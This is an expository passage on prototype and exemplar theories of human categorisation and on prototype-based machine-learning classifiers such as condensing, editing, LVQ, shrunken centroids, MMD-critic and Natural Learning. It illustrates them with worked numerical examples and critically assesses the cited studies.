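The prototype model's early advantage is small but reliable in both experiments. It is also about as large as it could be, since the advantage was only 0.07 when Smith and Minda simulated 500 learners who followed the prototype model exactly. The exemplar model's late advantage became reliable only with the longer training. In another version of the task, which had no exceptions, the prototype model again did better early on in the shorter experiment but not in the longer one.

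Smith and Minda conclude that people rely on prototypes at first and gradually come to rely on memorised words. They also checked whether the students had simply followed a rule about one or two letters, but even the best such rule for each student fitted much worse than the prototype model.

### Nosofsky's replies

Nosofsky replied that Smith and Minda had mixed up two questions: what people store, and how consistently they act on it. The basic exemplar model assumes that someone with 80% of the evidence for A answers A 80% of the time. A real person may answer A nearly every time. Nosofsky's version allows for this by raising both totals to a power, γ, before comparing them:

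**probability of answering A = S_A^γ / (S_A^γ + S_B^γ).**

When γ is 1, this is the original rule. Higher values make the answers more consistent.

Smith and Minda's words show what difference this makes. Early in training, students classified the typical words correctly but put the exceptions in the wrong group. With equal attention to every letter, and with c and γ chosen for illustration, the exemplar model predicts:

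| Sensitivity (c) | Power (γ) | Correct on the prototype | Correct on the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1 | 80% | 39% |
| 3.1 | 2 | 94% | 30% |
| 9.7 | 1 | 91% | 71% |

In the second row, the model stores only individual words but looks as if it uses prototypes, because it does very well on the typical word and usually gets the exception wrong. In the third row, higher sensitivity lets the stored exception outweigh its neighbours in the other group. The change that Smith and Minda describe could therefore be a change in how well people tell the words apart, with no change in what they store. Their fits are compatible with this, because sensitivity rose steadily during training.

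Nosofsky also objected that these experiments tested people only on words they had practised. When he and a colleague included new items, the exemplar model predicted people's choices better than the prototype models did. The objection is strong because the theories differ most about how people generalise. However, the exemplar model has an extra parameter that makes it more flexible, so its good fit is weaker evidence. The early results no longer count clearly against exemplar models, but they do not rule out early prototypes either.

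Goldstone and colleagues observe that researchers tend to find evidence for the theory they started with, partly because they choose the categories to test. Experiments with simple rules support rules, experiments with distortions of a single pattern support prototypes, and experiments with exceptions support exemplars. Goldstone and colleagues conclude that people use several strategies and adapt them to the categories they have to learn.

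### Prototypes and exemplars as estimates of a distribution

Both theories can be described in the same statistical terms. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an animal with certain features is a dog is proportional to how common dogs are, multiplied by how probable those features are among dogs. The same calculation for cats shows which category is more likely. Learning a category means estimating the second quantity, the probability of the features within the category, which statisticians call a probability density. Ashby and Alfonso-Reese proposed this view in 1995, and *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) sets it out as follows.

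A prototype model fits one curve of a fixed shape, such as a bell curve, to the whole category, with the prototype at its centre. If two categories are equally common and their curves have the same spread in every direction, choosing the more probable category is the same as applying the nearest-prototype rule.

An exemplar model places a small bump over every stored case and averages the bumps. Statisticians call this a kernel density estimate. If category A has n_A cases and category B has n_B, the average height of the bumps at the new item is S_A/n_A for A and S_B/n_B for B, apart from a constant that cancels. When the categories are as common as their numbers of stored cases suggest, Bayes' rule gives:

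**n_A × (S_A/n_A) / [n_A × (S_A/n_A) + n_B × (S_B/n_B)] = S_A / (S_A + S_B).**

This is exactly the context model's rule. Lower sensitivity makes the bumps wider, and wide bumps merge into one, so an exemplar model with low sensitivity can look like a prototype model.

Mixture models fall between prototype and exemplar models, using a few curves per category. A mixture model can represent uncomfortable rooms with only two curves, one for rooms that are too cold and one for rooms that are too hot, whereas an exemplar model would store a curve for every room.

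A single curve needs little data and is hardly affected by an odd case, but it cannot represent a category with an irregular shape. Many bumps can represent any shape, but they also reproduce the accidents of a small sample. It would therefore make sense for a learner to start with something like a prototype and add detail as cases accumulate, as Smith and Minda's students appeared to do. That this would work well does not show what people actually store.

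### Prototypes learned before labels

In most of these experiments, people get the right labels from the start. Zhang and colleagues used neural networks to test whether prototypes also help in semi-supervised learning, where the learner sees many unlabelled items first and gets labels only later.

Zhang and colleagues used variational autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress each image into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the image from that list. Each list is a point in the network's latent space, the feature space that it learns. They compared a standard version, which encourages the points to spread out in one round cloud, with a version that encourages them to gather around a chosen number of prototypes. These prototypes are artificial images that the network adjusts during training, so they are neither averages nor real cases.

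After the networks were trained on handwritten digits, each new image took its label from its nearest labelled neighbours in the latent space. Accuracy was 94.2% for the standard network, 97.8% for one with 20 prototypes and 98.1% for one with 500. When each image instead took the label of the single nearest prototype, accuracy fell to 92.5% with 500 prototypes and 86.6% with 20. With ten prototypes it was 68%, because they covered only eight of the ten digits. The best results came from organising the space around prototypes and then comparing new images with individual cases.

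The advantage depended on how distinct the categories were. For small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, accuracy was 41.3% without prototypes and between 40.6% and 42.2% with them. After Zhang and colleagues removed the four categories that people found most confusing, accuracy was 51.7% without prototypes and at least 55.3% with them. When they blurred the digits together with heavy noise, accuracy fell to 68.1% for a network with 20 prototypes, compared with 80.3% for the standard network. These results are consistent with the statistical argument that a few prototypes suit categories with simple boundaries. They also show a risk of learning without labels, since the clusters a learner finds may not match the categories people later name.

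### A rule with a few exceptions

Some psychologists have brought rules back in a weaker form. In 1994 Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley proposed that people look for a simple rule that works most of the time and memorise the exceptions. The rule can be wrong about some members, so people don't have to find a classical definition.

In the 5-4 problem, a learner might adopt the rule "A if the first feature is 1". This rule classifies seven of the nine items correctly, so the learner has to remember only two exceptions, 0111 in A and 1100 in B. Another learner might use the third feature in the same way, with 1101 and 0110 as the exceptions.

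This makes group averages hard to interpret. Learners who use the first rule put the new item 1001 in A, while those who use the second put it in B. If the two rules are equally popular, the group splits 50–50 even though each person is certain. In Medin and Schaffer's experiment, people put 1001 in A 59% of the time. Their context model predicted 64%, on the assumption that each person is unsure. The average alone cannot show which account is right, so Nosofsky and Palmeri tested their model on the full distribution of individuals' answer patterns.

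Goldstone and colleagues cite evidence for both parts of the theory. People remember an item in more detail when it is an exception than when it fits a simple description. But remembered cases influence people even when they know a rule that always works. They apply such a rule more accurately to items they have seen often, and doctors diagnose a skin disorder more easily when it resembles an earlier patient's, even in ways they know are irrelevant. Later models therefore apply a rule and compare the item with stored cases in parallel. People also differ in whether they tend to look for rules or learn individual cases.

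Rules with exceptions also reduce the burden on memory. An old objection to exemplar models is that people probably don't keep a separate record of every dog they have seen. A modified exemplar model can store only some cases, store only part of each, or merge repeated encounters with the same dog. In 2017, Ashby and Rosedahl proposed a model of the brain that makes the same numerical predictions as exemplar theory but creates no new memories of cases. In this model, learning changes the connections between sensory areas of the cortex and the striatum, a region deep in the brain. An exemplar model can therefore predict people's answers correctly without literally describing what they store.

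### A tree that holds both

MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, combine summaries and cases in a single structure. Their program, a version of Douglas Fisher's Cobweb (1987), sorts items into a branching tree. The points at the ends of the branches hold individual cases and work like exemplars. Each point above them works like a prototype, summarising everything below it by recording how often each feature value occurs. An earlier version, which Lian, Varma and MacLellan describe in *Cobweb* (2024), reproduced several findings about people, including typicality effects and the special status of the basic level.

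The program builds its tree so that knowing where an item belongs reveals as much as possible about its features. To classify a new item, it measures how much each concept c in the tree reveals about the item x:

**information = log [p(x given c) / p(x)].**

If the item's features have a probability of 1/2 within a concept and 1/8 overall, the ratio is 4, which is 2 bits of information. Predictions from more informative concepts receive more weight. Rosch's cue validity instead measures the probability of a category given a feature, but both measures favour categories whose members share features that other things lack.

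The program correctly predicted that 1010 is easier than 1110 in the 5-4 problem, and its predictions for the test items were nearly identical to the context model's. It also reproduced the students' course of learning for Smith and Minda's nonsense words. At first it misclassified the exceptions and did not improve on them, but later it began to classify them correctly.

The timing of this change depends on a number called α, which the program adds to every count before calculating a probability. Suppose a concept holds one case, whose first letter is "g" rather than "w". The estimated probability of "g" is (1 + α)/(1 + 2α), which is 0.92 when α is 0.1 but only 0.6 when α is 2. With six such cases, the estimate when α is 2 rises to 0.8. A high α therefore makes the program rely on large groups until an exception has occurred several times.

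MacLellan and colleagues chose α by hand, using 0.1 for the 5-4 problem and 2 for the nonsense words. When α was below 0.6, the program classified the exceptions correctly from the first stage, and the shift disappeared. Their result shows that one learning process can produce both kinds of behaviour, but the theory does not yet predict when a person will change from one to the other.

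## Classifiers that store a few reference cases

The nearest-neighbour classifier is the simplest machine counterpart of an exemplar model. It stores every labelled case and gives a new item the label of the closest one. The statisticians Fix and Hodges proposed rules of this kind in the early 1950s, and researchers have been trying to reduce the number of stored cases ever since. A smaller set takes less memory and less time to search, and it may be small enough for a person to read in full.

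### Every case in memory

The generalised context model adds up a new item's similarity to all the stored cases, whereas the nearest-neighbour classifier uses only the closest. The two give the same answers when the model's sensitivity is very high, because the closest case then outweighs all the others together. A common variant of the nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k closest cases and chooses the category that most of them belong to.

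The nearest-neighbour rule is surprisingly accurate for such a simple method. Suppose that 90% of the applicants with a certain income and savings repay their loans and 10% default. The best possible rule predicts that all of them will repay, and it is wrong 10% of the time. This unavoidable minimum is called the Bayes error. If the lender has a huge number of stored cases, the nearest neighbour will have almost the same income and savings as the new applicant, so its label is like a second draw from the same 90–10 mix. The prediction is wrong when the two labels differ, which happens 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. With any share p in place of 0.9, the error is 2p(1 − p), which is at most twice the Bayes error, the smaller of p and 1 − p. Angiulli (2007), in *Fast Nearest Neighbor Condensation for Large Data Sets Classification*, cites the general result that, with unlimited data,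 the rule's error is at most twice the Bayes error.

Psychologists want something else from a model of categorisation. Zubek and Kuncheva compare how the two fields work:

| | Psychology | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the cases | an experimenter designs or selects them | a random sample of the problem |
| What the model must match | the share of people who give each answer | the correct labels |
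| Test of success | a close fit to those shares | accuracy on new cases |

In the 5-4 problem, a nearest-neighbour classifier that stores all nine items classifies every one correctly, because each item is its own nearest neighbour. People made between three and six errors on each item while learning, so the classifier is a poor model of them. A psychological model can also fail by fitting one group's answers so closely that it does not apply to other people or items. Zubek and Kuncheva think psychologists have often neglected to check for this. They also suggest that the success of classifiers with reduced reference sets supports theories that mix prototypes and exemplars. But this is weak evidence about people, because the classifiers succeeded at predicting correct labels, not people's answers.

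### Condensing and editing

Suppose a lender has records of eight borrowers. Those with incomes of 10, 25, 31 and 42 thousand dollars defaulted, and those with incomes of 18, 56, 66 and 75 repaid. A classifier that stores all eight predicts repayment for incomes above 49 and for incomes between 14 and 21.5. It predicts repayment in the lower range only because of the borrower who earned 18.

In 1968 Peter Hart proposed a way to discard cases while still labelling all the training data correctly. The method is called condensing, and it has three steps:

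1. Put the first case in a store and leave the rest in a bin.
2. Go through the bin, and whenever the stored cases give a case the wrong label, move that case to the store.
3. Repeat step 2 until a complete pass moves nothing.

If the lender starts with the lowest income, the store first contains only the borrower with an income of 10, who defaulted. This case gives the wrong prediction for the borrower at 18, who repaid, so that case moves to the store. The borrower at 25 defaulted, but the closest stored case is now 18, so 25 moves too. The stored cases label 31 and 42 correctly but not 56. Once 56 moves to the store, they also label 66 and 75 correctly. On the second pass, 42 is closer to 56 than to 25, so it gets the wrong prediction and moves to the store. The third pass changes nothing. The store now contains 10, 18, 25, 42 and 56, and it gives the same prediction as the full set for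 every possible income.

The result depends on the order of the cases. Starting from the highest income stores six cases, including 75, which is far from any boundary. The smallest set that labels all eight borrowers correctly has only four cases (10, 18, 31 and 56), but its upper boundary is at 43.5 instead of 49, so it does not preserve all the original predictions. Angiulli notes that finding the smallest such set is computationally intractable in general.

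Condensing mostly keeps cases next to a boundary. Among those who defaulted, 42 is closest in income to the main group who repaid, and 56 is the member of that group closest to those who defaulted. Rosch and Mervis found that members that resemble a neighbouring category are less typical, so many of the "prototypes" that condensing stores are poor examples of their categories. Zubek and Kuncheva compare the method to exemplar theories because it stores exceptions. They also match it with SUSTAIN, a 2004 psychological model by Love, Medin and Gureckis that adds a cluster whenever it classifies a case wrongly.

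Wilson's *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data* (1972) describes a method, called editing, that does roughly the opposite. It finds each case's k nearest neighbours among the other cases and marks the case for deletion if most of those neighbours have a different label. After checking every case, it deletes the marked ones and uses the rest to classify new cases by the nearest-neighbour rule.

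With k set to 3, the neighbours of 18 are 25, 10 and 31. All three defaulted, so editing deletes 18. The neighbours of 42 are 31, 56 and 25. Two of them defaulted, so 42 stays. The other six borrowers also stay, which leaves a single boundary at 49. Condensing these seven, starting from the lowest income, then reduces the set to 10, 42 and 56 without moving the boundary.

Deleting the borrower with an income of 18 improves the classifier if that person repaid by luck or a clerk recorded the loan wrongly. But if a subsidy helps people with incomes near 18 to repay, deleting the case removes evidence of a real pattern.

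Wilson showed that editing helps a great deal when data are plentiful. In the group where 90% repay, editing keeps a stored case that repaid if at least two of its three neighbours repaid, which has a probability of 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. A case that defaulted is kept with a probability of 0.028. Of the cases kept, 99.7% repaid, so the nearest-neighbour rule makes about 10.3% errors instead of 18%, almost as few as the best possible rule. In one of Wilson's calculations, with two bell curves that overlap slightly, editing with three neighbours reduced the error to about a tenth above the minimum.

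Editing tends to keep the more typical cases but does not merge them into a single case. Zubek and Kuncheva know of no psychological model that works this way. They suggest that psychologists had little reason to develop one because the classic experiments contained no noisy cases for a learner to ignore.

### Averages and adjusted points

A classifier can also store computed points instead of actual cases. The nearest-centroid classifier, for example, stores the average of each category and applies the nearest-prototype rule. Among the eight borrowers, the average income is 27 for those who defaulted and 53.75 for those who repaid. The boundary is halfway between these averages, at about 40.4, so the classifier misclassifies the borrowers with incomes of 18 and 42.

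Averages become hard to use when there are thousands of features. Tibshirani, Hastie and colleagues (2002), in *Diagnosis of multiple cancer types by shrunken centroids of gene expression*, wanted to distinguish four types of childhood tumour by the activity of 2,308 genes, with only 63 training samples. Ordinary centroids misclassified 5 of 20 test samples and used every gene. The researchers therefore measured how far each gene's average for a tumour type lay from its average over all the samples:

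**d = (type average − overall average) / standard error**

The standard error is larger for genes that vary more among tumours of the same type. The method adds a small constant to it to keep genes with very low activity from producing large values of d by chance. It then moves every d towards zero by a fixed amount, Δ, stopping at zero. The prototype for each tumour type is the overall average plus the standard error times the reduced d.

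Suppose a gene has an overall average of 2, an average of 5 for one tumour type, and a standard error of 0.5. Then d is 6. If Δ is 4.34, the reduced d is 1.66, and the stored value is 2 + 0.5 × 1.66 = 2.83. If the type average were 4 instead, d would be 4, which is less than Δ, so the reduced d would be zero and the stored value would be the overall average, 2. A gene whose reduced d is zero for all four types no longer affects the classification.

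Tibshirani and colleagues chose a Δ of 4.34 by repeatedly setting aside a tenth of the training samples and predicting their types. This left 43 genes, and the classifier made no errors on the 20 test samples. The test was small, so a classifier with a true error rate of 10% would still get all 20 right about one time in eight. For leukaemia, the Δ with the fewest errors in such checks kept about 1,000 genes, so they chose a larger Δ that kept 21. *Different thresholding methods on Nearest Shrunken Centroid algorithm* (2025) also criticises this way of shrinking for keeping too many features.

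The shrunken centroid captures only part of what Rosch meant by typicality. It drops a gene that is equally active in all four tumours, although a family-resemblance score would give that gene the greatest possible weight because every tumour has it. The shrunken centroid is closer to cue validity, because it keeps the features that help to tell the categories apart.

Learning vector quantization, or LVQ, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the 1980s, adjusts its prototypes one training case at a time. For each case x, the program finds the closest prototype p and moves it:

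**if the labels match: new p = p + a(x − p)**

**if they differ: new p = p − a(x − p)**

The learning rate, a, is a small number that usually falls during training. Suppose the program starts from the averages 27 and 53.75, with a at 0.1, and is given the borrower who earned 42 and defaulted. The closest prototype, 53.75, has the wrong label, so the program moves it away from 42 by a tenth of the distance, to about 54.9. Two more corrections for the same borrower move it to about 57.6. This raises the boundary to 42.3, so the program now classifies the borrower correctly.

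Someone who defaulted has therefore moved the prototype for borrowers who repaid. A defaulter would not move the average of that category, which depends only on the category's own members. Typicality also depends partly on the contrasting category, so in this respect LVQ is closer to Rosch and Mervis's account than a plain average is. But if several LVQ prototypes share one cluster of cases, they spread out to cover it. Zubek and Kuncheva therefore warn that these prototypes may not be the most typical examples of their category.

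### Cases chosen for people to read

An adjusted point can be impossible to interpret. If the cases are English words, a weighted average of several hundred of them means nothing to a reader. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, therefore choose real cases, and their main aim is to help specialists understand a large data set. Each prototype covers the training cases within a fixed radius. A good set covers most cases with prototypes of their own category, covers few with prototypes of another, and is small. Bien and Tibshirani combine these aims in one cost:

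**cost = cases left uncovered + wrong coverings + λ × number of prototypes**

They usually set λ to 1 divided by the number of training cases, so the size of the set only breaks ties. Finding the best set is again intractable, so their preferred program repeatedly adds the prototype that lowers the objective function most and stops when no addition would lower it.

For the eight borrowers and a radius of 12, the program chooses 31, which covers 25, 31 and 42, and 66, which covers 56, 66 and 75. Adding 10 would cover one more borrower who defaulted, but it would also wrongly cover 18, so the program stops. The methods store very different incomes:

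| Method | Stored incomes | Predicts repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | all eight | from 14 to 21.5, and above 49 |
| Condensing | 10, 18, 25, 42, 56 | from 14 to 21.5, and above 49 |
| Editing | all except 18 | above 49 |
| Editing, then condensing | 10, 42, 56 | above 49 |
| Averages | 27, 53.75 | above 40.4 |
| Covering | 31, 66 | above 48.5 |

Covering makes almost the same predictions as editing followed by condensing, but only covering stores a typical member of each group. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a classifier's prototypes are typical.

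Bien and Tibshirani also tested the method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits from US ZIP codes. They used a distance measure that ignores differences such as the thickness and slant of the strokes. The method kept 493 of the 1,194 zeros but only 7 of the 1,005 ones, because people write the digit 1 in much the same way. Its lowest test error was 2.49%, compared with 3.09% for a classifier that stored every image.

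However, that result required 3,372 prototypes, far too many for anyone to study, and each of the last 2,914 covered only itself. The researchers illustrate the data with the first 88, which are a much better summary but a less accurate classifier. They also acknowledge that 2.49% is somewhat optimistic because it is the lowest of many results on the same test images.

A reader shown only a real case has to guess which of its features matter. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) therefore describes each cluster with a real case and a list of its important features. In a collection of recipes, one cluster had "Generic Chili Recipe" as its prototype and beer, chili powder and tomato as its important ingredients.

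The model assumes that each feature of a case comes from one of the clusters, so a film fan can combine the tastes of a typical horror viewer and a typical action viewer. If the feature is important to the cluster, it probably copies the prototype's value. Otherwise, every value is equally likely on average. In the settings that Kim and colleagues used for a set of drawn faces, the prototype's value for an important feature has a weight of 51 and every other value has a weight of 1. If colour is important to a cluster, the prototype is green and there are three possible colours, a face that takes its colour from that cluster is green with an average probability of 51/53, or 96%. The program then searches for the clusters, prototypes and important features that best account for the data.

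The model finds clusters without using category labels, but it does not classify cases on its own. To predict a label, Kim and colleagues passed each case's mixture of clusters to a separate classifier. A prototype can therefore describe a cluster accurately without explaining how the classifier used that cluster. In a test, 24 people matched recipes to clusters correctly 86% of the time when they saw a prototype's ingredients, and 71% of the time when they saw the top ingredients from a standard topic model. They did not see which ingredients were important, so the result supports showing people real cases but is not evidence that marking the important features helps.

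Even well-chosen prototypes leave out unusual cases. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, therefore add "criticisms", cases that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, first picks prototypes whose distribution resembles that of the whole data set. It then looks for cases where the two distributions still differ:

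**gap(x) = average similarity of x to all cases − average similarity of x to the prototypes**

The criticisms are the cases with the largest gaps, positive or negative, and an extra term in the calculation favours criticisms that differ from one another. Suppose the prototypes for the eight borrowers are 31 and 66, and similarity is e^(−distance/10). Among the other six, the largest gaps are 0.17 for 10 and 0.15 for 18, and none of the rest exceeds 0.05. The covering method also left out 10 and 18. The calculation doesn't use the labels, so it selects 18 because it is far from both prototypes, not because that borrower repaid on a low income.

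For photographs of dogs, the criticisms included dogs in costumes and a black-and-white picture. In a pilot study, people assigned animals to groups correctly 87.5% of the time when shown both prototypes and criticisms, and 75% of the time when shown prototypes alone. The study had only four participants, a weakness Jitkrittum (2017) pointed out in slides also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*

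*SAMOSA* (2025), a paper on choosing images for people to label, equates prototypes and criticisms with typical and atypical samples. But MMD-critic's typical cases are those that resemble many others in a feature space, whereas Rosch measured typicality by asking people. The two measures will agree only if the features capture the similarities that people notice.

### Fewer features and evidence from absence

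Recent work on LVQ has tried to make its decisions easier to follow by reducing the number of features. Kaden, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Feature Sparseness while Preserving Reliable Classification for Prototype-Based Models*, start from a later version of LVQ that adjusts two prototypes at a time. For each training case, d⁺ is the squared distance to the closest prototype with the correct label, and d⁻ the squared distance to the closest with a wrong one. Training reduces

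**(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻),**

which is negative when the classifier is right. The program also learns a matrix that transforms the features before it measures distance, so that useful features and combinations count for more. Kaden and colleagues add a penalty for every feature still in use and slowly increase it. They score the classifier with a correlation that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. The table gives the average number of features left when the loss first became statistically detectable:

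| Data | Features at first | Score at first | Features left | Score then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 30 | 0.962 | 15.0 | 0.936 |
| Wines | 13 | 0.976 | 8.3 | 0.965 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.533 | 4.4 | 0.478 |
| Cancer patients | 60 | 0.680 | 51.8 | 0.633 |

The method removed about half the features from the breast tumour data with little loss in performance. It removed few from the cancer patients' data, which other researchers had already cut to 60. A short list of features is easier to check, but the prototypes are points in the transformed space, so a doctor cannot read one as a patient's record.

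Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, change what a prototype can contribute. Their network stores "components", which several categories can share and which can count as evidence by being absent. The Bayesian Case Model had found something similar in handwritten digits, where a blank area on the left helps to distinguish a 7 from a 9. In the newer network, each component has a similarity s to the image, between 0 and 1. For each category it also has a weight and a probability r that it should be present. The score for a category is the sum, over all components, of

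**weight × [r × s + (1 − r) × (1 − s)].**

The weights for a category add up to 1. Suppose two components, a slanted stroke and a loop, are equally weighted. A 7 should have the stroke but not the loop, and a 9 should have both. An image with similarities of 0.9 to the stroke and 0.1 to the loop scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.9 as a 7 and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 as a 9.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, this network reached 87.4% accuracy with 20 components. A version that could not use absence as evidence reached 77.3%, and the LVQ method with two prototypes per digit reached 80.5%. A similar network with unrestricted weights reached 92.2%, so restricting the weights lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Saralajew and colleagues restrict them because a large weight can make a distant stored point affect the decision more than the closest one, which would mislead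 a reader who looked only at the closest point.

Stored points also make it possible to guarantee that small changes to an input will not alter its label. Suppose a classifier gives each applicant the label of the nearest prototype, and one applicant is 9 units from the nearest prototype with one label and 26 units from the nearest prototype with the other. Changing the applicant's data by a distance t can increase the smaller distance by at most t and reduce the larger by at most t, so the label cannot change unless t is at least (26 − 9)/2 = 8.5.

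Saralajew and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for their network and train one version to strengthen it. For changes of length 1 to the digit images, they could guarantee correct labels for 15.2% of the test images with this version, compared with 32.3% for the LVQ method. When they attacked the classifiers with changes of up to that size, this version still labelled 62.8% of the images correctly and the LVQ method 59.6%, so the guarantees are sound but very cautious. The version without the special training withstood the attacks better, with 68.1% labelled correctly, although the guarantee covered only 0.2% of its labels.

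Whole-image prototypes become impractical for large photographs. Saralajew and colleagues calculate that an LVQ classifier with one prototype for each of the thousand categories in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, would need 150 million numbers, while a standard neural network for the same task needs 26 million. Researchers have therefore moved the comparison into a network's latent space, where a person can no longer check directly why two images count as close. Saralajew and colleagues call such networks, including their own, partially interpretable at best.

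## Proposals to build prototype theory into machine learning

Most of the classifiers described so far share the word "prototype" with Rosch's theory, but a programmer could justify using them without the theory. Some researchers argue that programs should use prototypes because people do. Fanaee-T (2024), in *Natural Learning*, traces decision trees to Aristotle's theory of categories and proposes to replace them with a classifier that stores one real case per class. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, want programs that make predictions from tables of data to explain those predictions with prototypical parts, which in a table are small groups of features with characteristic values.

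### One real case per class

Fanaee-T's classifier, also called Natural Learning, separates two classes, such as patients with and without a disease. It stores one training case from each class and a short list of features. It gives a new case the label of the stored case that is closer on those features. A lender using it could tell applicants that their income, employment status and age together resemble a rejected prototype more than an accepted one.

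The simplest way to find the two cases would be to test every pair with every subset of the features. But 20 features already have more than a million subsets, and some of Fanaee-T's data sets have 10,935 features. Natural Learning therefore uses each training case to suggest one pair:

1. Start with all the features.
2. For each training case, find its nearest neighbour in its own class and its nearest neighbour in the other class.
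3. Keep only the features on which the case is closer to the neighbour from its own class.
4. If at least two features remain, treat the two neighbours as prototypes, use them to label all the training cases, and count the errors.
5. Keep the pair with the fewest errors and its features. Repeat from step 2 with only those features, until no more drop out.

In one of Fanaee-T's examples, a case has the value 0 on a certain feature, its neighbour from the same class has 0.75, and its neighbour from the other class has 0.25. The case is closer to the neighbour from the other class, so the program drops the feature. On another feature, the three values are 1, 0.75 and 0. The case is now closer to the neighbour from its own class, so the program keeps the feature.

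An invented example with four loan applicants shows the whole procedure. The features run from 0 to 1, and the program uses straight-line distance:

| Applicant | Decision | Income | Savings | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | approved | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Q | approved | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| R | refused | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| S | refused | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The program starts with P, whose nearest neighbours are Q and R. P is closer to Q in income and savings but closer to R in age, so the program drops age. On the other two features, Q and R label all four applicants correctly, so no later pair can do better. Without age, however, P's nearest refused neighbour is S, not R. In the second pass, Q and S also label all four correctly and the program drops no more features, so it stops and stores Q and S.

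A classifier that assigns each case to the nearer of two stored cases, measured by straight-line distance, always has a straight boundary. This one approves anyone whose income and savings, on these scales, add up to more than 1.1. The differences between the stored cases act as weights, although Fanaee-T says the method estimates none. Q exceeds S by 0.5 on both features, so the features count equally.

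### Results on medical data

Fanaee-T tested the method on 17 medical data sets, nine of which record the activity of 10,935 genes. Splitting each data set in ten different ways gave 170 test sets. The rival methods included random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Their average accuracy compares with Natural Learning's as follows:

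| Method | Accuracy relative to Natural Learning | Share of features used |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Learning | – | 12% |
| Decision tree | 1.5 points lower | 30% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.7 points lower | – |
| Logistic regression | 13.5 points lower | 43% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 14 points lower | – |
| Random forest | 1 to 2 points higher | 42% |
| Linear support vector machine | 1 to 2 points higher | – |
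| Deep neural network | 1 to 2 points higher | – |

These are good results for a classifier that stores two cases. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of linear discriminant analysis, a much older method that compares a case with the average of each class. These results therefore give little reason to prefer real cases to averages for accuracy.

Fanaee-T also compared the methods by F-measure, which combines the share of a method's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. By this measure, Natural Learning did not differ significantly from decision trees, so its advantage over them depends on the choice of score.

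Accuracy can be misleading when one class is much larger than the other. In the paper's best-known example, Natural Learning distinguishes colon cancer from other cancers with 98.05% accuracy, using three genes and two stored patients. But 81.49% of the patients in this data set do not have colon cancer, so a program that always answered "not colon cancer" would be right that often. Natural Learning still makes only about a tenth as many errors. The 98.05% figure matches three errors among 154 patients, so it probably comes from just one of the ten test sets. Likewise, the 98.25% reported for breast tumours matches one error among 57 patients, and a second error would have lowered it to 96.5%.

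The significance tests also overstate the evidence. Fanaee-T applied them to all 170 test sets, citing Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006). But Demšar uses the number of data sets as the sample size, which here is 17, because repeated splits of the same patients are not independent. The smallest difference that counts as significant shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so using 170 makes it about 3.2 times too small. The 1.5-point advantage over decision trees may therefore not be significant.

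Fanaee-T measured interpretability by counting features and stored cases and did not test the explanations on users. A low count can be misleading. For example, Natural Learning distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s with 99.5% accuracy by comparing three pixels with the same pixels in two stored images. People shown the whole images as an explanation would notice a loop and a straight stroke, although neither shape as a whole affected the decision.

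### A rule about petals

Before introducing the full algorithm, Fanaee-T applies the exhaustive search to a standard set of measurements of iris flowers. The search produces a rule for telling two species apart. A flower is Setosa if its petal length is closer to 1.4 centimetres than to 3.3, and Versicolour otherwise. Both numbers are petal lengths of real flowers in the training data. The rule labelled every test flower correctly.

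The midpoint between 1.4 and 3.3 is 2.35, so the rule is to test whether the petal is shorter than 2.35 centimetres, which is a decision tree with one question. Whether this rule counts as Aristotelian or as prototype theory therefore depends on whether someone states the threshold or names the two flowers.

The flowers might still make the rule easier to understand if they were typical of their species, but a Versicolour petal of 3.3 centimetres is unusually short. The average in this data set is about 4.3. Storing the average lengths of the two species, 1.5 and 4.3, would put the boundary at 2.9 and also label every flower correctly, so choosing flowers by accuracy alone does not favour typical ones.

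The full Natural Learning algorithm requires at least two features, so it cannot produce a tree with one question. Its boundary can also slope across several features, whereas an ordinary decision tree has to approximate a slope in steps, using separate questions. Fanaee-T also objects to trees for a practical reason unrelated to psychology. A deep tree may classify two applicants by different features because they follow different branches, which makes it hard to see how the features work together overall, whereas Natural Learning compares everyone on the same short list of features.

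### Earlier prototype classifiers

Fanaee-T calls Natural Learning the first interpretable prototype-based classifier. Bien and Tibshirani's "Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification" had already presented one in 2011, and Fanaee-T cites it. Fanaee-T objects that this and other earlier methods do not limit each class to one prototype or reduce the number of features. These differences would make Natural Learning simpler, but not the first interpretable method.

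Some earlier methods also meet both conditions. Shrunken centroids store one average per class and drop the genes that do not help separate the classes. Fanaee-T cites the 2002 paper that introduced them, but as an example of a method without this ability. The classifiers in *Sparse ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ Center Classifiers* (Calafiore and Fracastoro, 2019) also store one centre per class and select the features at the same time, and they are guaranteed to find the best set by their criterion.

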